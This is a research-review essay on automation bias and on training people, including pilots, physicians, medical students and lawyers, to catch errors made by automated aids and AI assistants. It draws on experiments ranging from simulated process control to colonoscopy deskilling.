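None of the training reduced omission errors, although the third group had specifically learned to monitor the gauges when the aid was silent. One possible reason is that a wrong instruction on the screen can remind a trainee of the lesson, but nothing prompts them when the aid fails to flag an event. Students also had to keep steering, which competed for their attention.

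In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a parallel experiment with professional airline crews. Neither the training about automation bias nor the prompt to verify had any effect on the pilots. The pilots in the engine-fire experiment had known the right rule and broken it, so professionals may gain less than students from being told why they should check.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that both problems affect experts as well as beginners. This doesn't rule out reducing the bias. Skitka's third group still made many commission errors, but about a third fewer than the first. Manzey had also helped run experiments in which a different kind of training changed people's behavior.

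### Letting trainees experience the failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the aid gave some people false diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had received false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

The training's effect on commission errors is less certain. People who followed a false diagnosis in the final test had generally checked less, so training that increases checking should prevent some of these errors. But a lack of interest in the task could cause people both to check less and to be misled, and the researchers accepted that their training might not eliminate the risk.

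Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked the next diagnosis carefully, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) therefore tested the opposite training, in which the aid gave correct diagnoses but sometimes failed to raise the alarm.

The study had usable data from 23 engineering students, who ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. In a four-hour first session, they learned to find faults by hand. In the second, they trained with the aid on ten faults. For one group, the aid missed two of the ten, and the researchers made sure the trainees learned of both misses. For the other group, it detected all ten, but the researchers warned the trainees that it could fail. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and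 thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Experienced missed alarms in training | Only heard about possible failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

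Trainees who had experienced missed alarms were much better at catching the first fault the alarm missed, but no better at catching the false diagnosis. They learned that the alarm could fail, but didn't conclude that the same aid's diagnoses might be wrong too. With only about a dozen people in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but in both experiments each kind of failure taught people to watch for that kind.

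By the second missed fault, the group that had received only warnings did almost as well as the group with special training, presumably because its members had learned the same lesson from the first. Discovering a single failure may be enough to make people check. Staging that failure in training lets them learn from it without anyone getting hurt. In many offices, people never discover the first failure, so they can't learn from it.

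About a fifth of the people who followed the false diagnosis had first looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. They needed practice at interpreting the readings, or at trusting their own interpretation over the aid's diagnosis, rather than at checking more readings.

These results suggest that a lawyer who has been fooled by a case an AI invented will look up the next citation but may still accept a false description of a real case. Similarly, a radiologist who has seen an AI raise false alarms may not search more carefully when it leaves a mammogram unmarked. Nobody has tested this with language models, whose failures are also harder to sort into types than those of an aid with two functions.

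### Why a warning wears off

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a simple formula for how people combine a warning with experience. Suppose that someone has been told how reliable an assistant is, and then sees n of its answers, of which m prove right. The person's belief about its reliability becomes

(k × s + m) / (k + n),

where s is the stated reliability and k is the number of observed answers that the statement is worth. Suppose the trainer says that the assistant is right 80% of the time, and the trainee gives this as much weight as ten answers. After 50 answers in a row that prove right, the trainee believes that the assistant is right (8 + 50) / 60, or about 97%, of the time. The warning has almost worn off. In the theory, people then check less, unless the task forces them to.

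The formula explains why a lecture on AI's weaknesses may do little for someone who then works with a good system every day. It also explains why trainers might prefer to show trainees some errors, since trainees will trust the assistant less for as long as they remember them. But it doesn't fit the Berlin results closely. If the next answer after those 50 is wrong, the belief falls only from 97% to 95%, whereas a single missed alarm seems to have made the warned group far more watchful. Either people react to a failure much more strongly than an average would suggest, or a tiny loss of trust can greatly increase checking. The formula also assigns one reliability to the whole assistant, while the Berlin trainees evidently judged its alarms and diagnoses separately. Trattner has tested the theory in simulations but not yet on people.

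### Learning to distrust the machine without learning to spot its errors

A more recent experiment with chatbots confirms that people need to find out about the errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. Depending on the group, the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth tested how much influence the AI still had. In some versions of the experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

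When participants got this feedback, they relied on the AI that was always right 67% of the time and on the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the AI that was wrong in all four conversations still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Participants began with high trust, which fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

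The questions were deliberately difficult, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options per question. People who know a subject well would presumably notice some of the errors themselves, so the result applies best to professionals who review AI output near the limits of their knowledge.

Even with feedback, participants mostly learned to distrust the AI. Jones and colleagues found little evidence that the AI was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, except when participants were already very confident of their answer. Trusting an assistant less across the board is the right response if it is always wrong, but if it is right 95% of the time, doing so would lead people to reject many correct answers as well.

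People also seem to respond more to the number of errors than to what the errors reveal. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people could use a diagram-generating AI that was made to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Participants who saw more errors used it less. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. So trainers can't assume that people will draw wider conclusions from a surprising mistake.

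An alternative is to teach people where a model tends to go wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked why an earlier attempt by Mozannar and others had not made people more accurate at answering questions with a language model's help. They used two measures to judge whether a topic was worth teaching as a weakness. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the topic, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers on the topic divided by the number of right ones. Teaching a topic with low coverage would do little good, and teaching one with a low error ratio would make people doubt too many correct answers.

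On 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five topics in which it got at least a third of the problems wrong, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a newer model, had only one such topic, so someone who learned it perfectly would be on guard for only 11.2% of that model's errors. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors may be too scattered to teach as a short list. Finding the patterns automatically was also unreliable, and someone would have to repeat the search for every new model.

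In the researchers' own user study, people who had learned the failure patterns were better at predicting when the model would be wrong. Accuracy with the model's help had not improved, probably because someone who correctly doubts an answer may still be unable to work out the right one. A professional who knows the subject should be better able to correct an answer they rightly doubt, but the study didn't test professionals.

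### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians from Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

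Physicians who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed recommendations also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If errors in the three flawed cases did not lower accuracy in the sound ones, the physicians got about 62% of first-choice diagnoses right in the flawed cases, compared with roughly 90% when the advice was sound. The 62% doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors, because some never saw them: only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who did may have been more vulnerable to its errors than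 the average suggests.

The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

A shorter course for medical students has the same limitation. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of the 185 students in the sample, 65 became more accurate after using it and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did. The students therefore knew when the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved. The researchers recommend a discussion with a teacher afterward, which would supply the missing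 feedback.

### Practice on planted errors

Planted errors would let trainers give that feedback on every case. A 2026 review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. It also recommends that clinicians assess the patient before seeing the advice, and pause when the advice conflicts with their bedside findings. However, a search found no 2026 trial that trained professionals on planted AI errors and then tested whether they caught new ones. The Berlin experiments, which used students and a much simpler machine, remain the closest evidence.

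Such training could also do harm if the correction is missing or comes too late. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. Beginners may not know enough to recognize a plausible error, so a teacher who plants one has to make sure they find out about it.

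### Learning a diagnosis with AI's help

Students can also train with an AI that is mostly right. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, tested this in a field experiment with 336 medical students who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Some students saw an AI's assessment while they learned, some while they practiced on real patients' scans, some during both and some never. The AI gave a probability of cancer and described six features of the scan.

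Students who never saw the AI diagnosed 68% of the practice scans correctly. The figure was 71% for those who had it only in training, 75% for those who had it only in practice, and 81% for those who had it in both. The researchers estimated that experienced radiologists score between 78% and 93% on similar tasks.

The study reports how often the students who used AI in practice disagreed with it when it was wrong and when it was right. The last column below applies the first section's condition for when review reduces errors.

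| Training | Disagreed when the AI was wrong | Disagreed when the AI was right | AI error rate above which their review would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 67% | 23% | 26% |
| With AI | 65% | 16% | 20% |

Training with the AI didn't help students catch more of its errors, but it made them less likely to reject its correct answers. Measuring only the catch rate would not have shown this improvement. The second group's overall accuracy implies that the AI was wrong on roughly 10% to 20% of the scans, so these students probably did no better than the AI alone.

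The kind of error students made also depended on when they had AI. Students who had it in practice but not in training raised far fewer false alarms than students who never had it, but the share of cancers they detected was 9 percentage points lower. Students who had AI in both phases detected a share about 5 points higher than those who never had it, although this difference was not statistically significant. Students who trained without AI hesitated to act on its correct warnings in borderline cases, He and colleagues think.

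A second experiment tested how well students did after losing the AI. One group had its help for the first 15 of 30 practice scans and then worked alone. On the last 15, this group was 10 percentage points more accurate than students who had never had AI. Another group, which had seen only the AI's probabilities in training and not the features, was 5 points more accurate than the students without AI. Using AI had therefore taught these beginners something they could apply without it.

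### Whether skills survive once a machine takes over

Experienced professionals face a different risk, called deskilling. They already have the skill, but they may lose it if they stop using it. That would make them worse at reviewing AI output, because a doctor has to be able to find a cancer without the AI to catch one that the AI has overlooked.

NASA's Stephen Casner and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying how much of the automation worked, according to Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014). They also made the airspeed indicator, altimeter and heading indicator fail, and asked the pilots every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

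The pilots had mostly kept their hand skills, including controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. When an instrument failed, they usually noticed that something was wrong but weren't good at finding the cause. Most pilots in the Delft study likewise noticed the effects of ice, but few identified the cause.

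Casner compares hand skills to riding a bicycle, which people retain once they have learned it well, but says that with thinking skills "it's use it or lose it". The study tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so it can't show how good their thinking skills were before they relied on automation. Casner also says that airlines don't really teach pilots how to plan an investigation of a fault. Some of the weakness may therefore come from skills the pilots never learned, which would call for different training from skills they had lost.

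The team found that how well pilots keep their thinking skills might depend on whether they actively supervise the automation or let their minds wander. It recommended extra practice in the simulator or on real flights. Some airlines already encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally. If the team is right, this helps most when the pilots also navigate for themselves, because flying by hand while a computer works out the route mainly exercises hand-flying skills, which last anyway.

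Evidence of an actual decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

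A fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, would be serious if three months of using AI caused it. But the study was observational, as Trattner notes, and something else may have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also didn't compare these centers with similar ones that had not introduced AI.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have searched less carefully on days without AI because they had grown used to its help, much as Snellman's forecasters may have lost interest more than ability. How quickly they recover would help distinguish these explanations, since a doctor who has become careless should improve soon after hearing about the decline, while one who has lost skill should need practice. Carelessness would also complicate the remedy, because regular sessions without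 AI would maintain a skill only if doctors took them as seriously as they did before AI.

### Making the learner do the thinking

AI helped the medical students but may have hurt the Polish doctors, and these findings may be compatible. The students were beginners who could learn a lot from mostly correct examples, and they had to combine the AI's assessment with the scan to reach their own diagnosis. Doctors who have already mastered colonoscopy have less to learn from an AI that points to a growth, and they may get less practice at searching.

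Other experiments that Trattner reviews suggest that how much people learn depends heavily on what the AI leaves for them to do. High-school students who practiced mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam without it than students who had practiced alone. When the chatbot gave hints instead of answers, this harm largely disappeared. Management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterward knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. In three experiments on judging the nutrients in meals, people learned from an AI's explanations when it made no recommendation. When they made a decision and then saw the AI's recommendation with its explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right.

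Trattner therefore distinguishes tasks that people can complete by copying the AI from tasks that require them to check. For example, an advertisement claims that a drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only trial was done on trained athletes. An AI correctly says that the evidence is insufficient. If the trainer asks only whether the evidence supports the claim, a trainee can copy this answer without reading about the trial. If the trainer asks what change to the trial would make it support the claim, the trainee has to notice that it studied the wrong people.

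The theory predicts that such questions will preserve skill even when the AI is always right, because people have to check its work to answer them, whether or not they doubt it. If this is correct, trainers could use them to maintain skills without planting errors. For instance, a lawyer might have to say which fact in a cited case would make it useless to the client, and an auditor might have to say which assumption would reverse an AI's conclusion about a loan. Trattner proposes testing people months later, on new subjects and without the AI. The Berlin experiment on missed alarms and Skitka's training experiment both tested people in the same session as their training, so neither shows how long the effects of training last.
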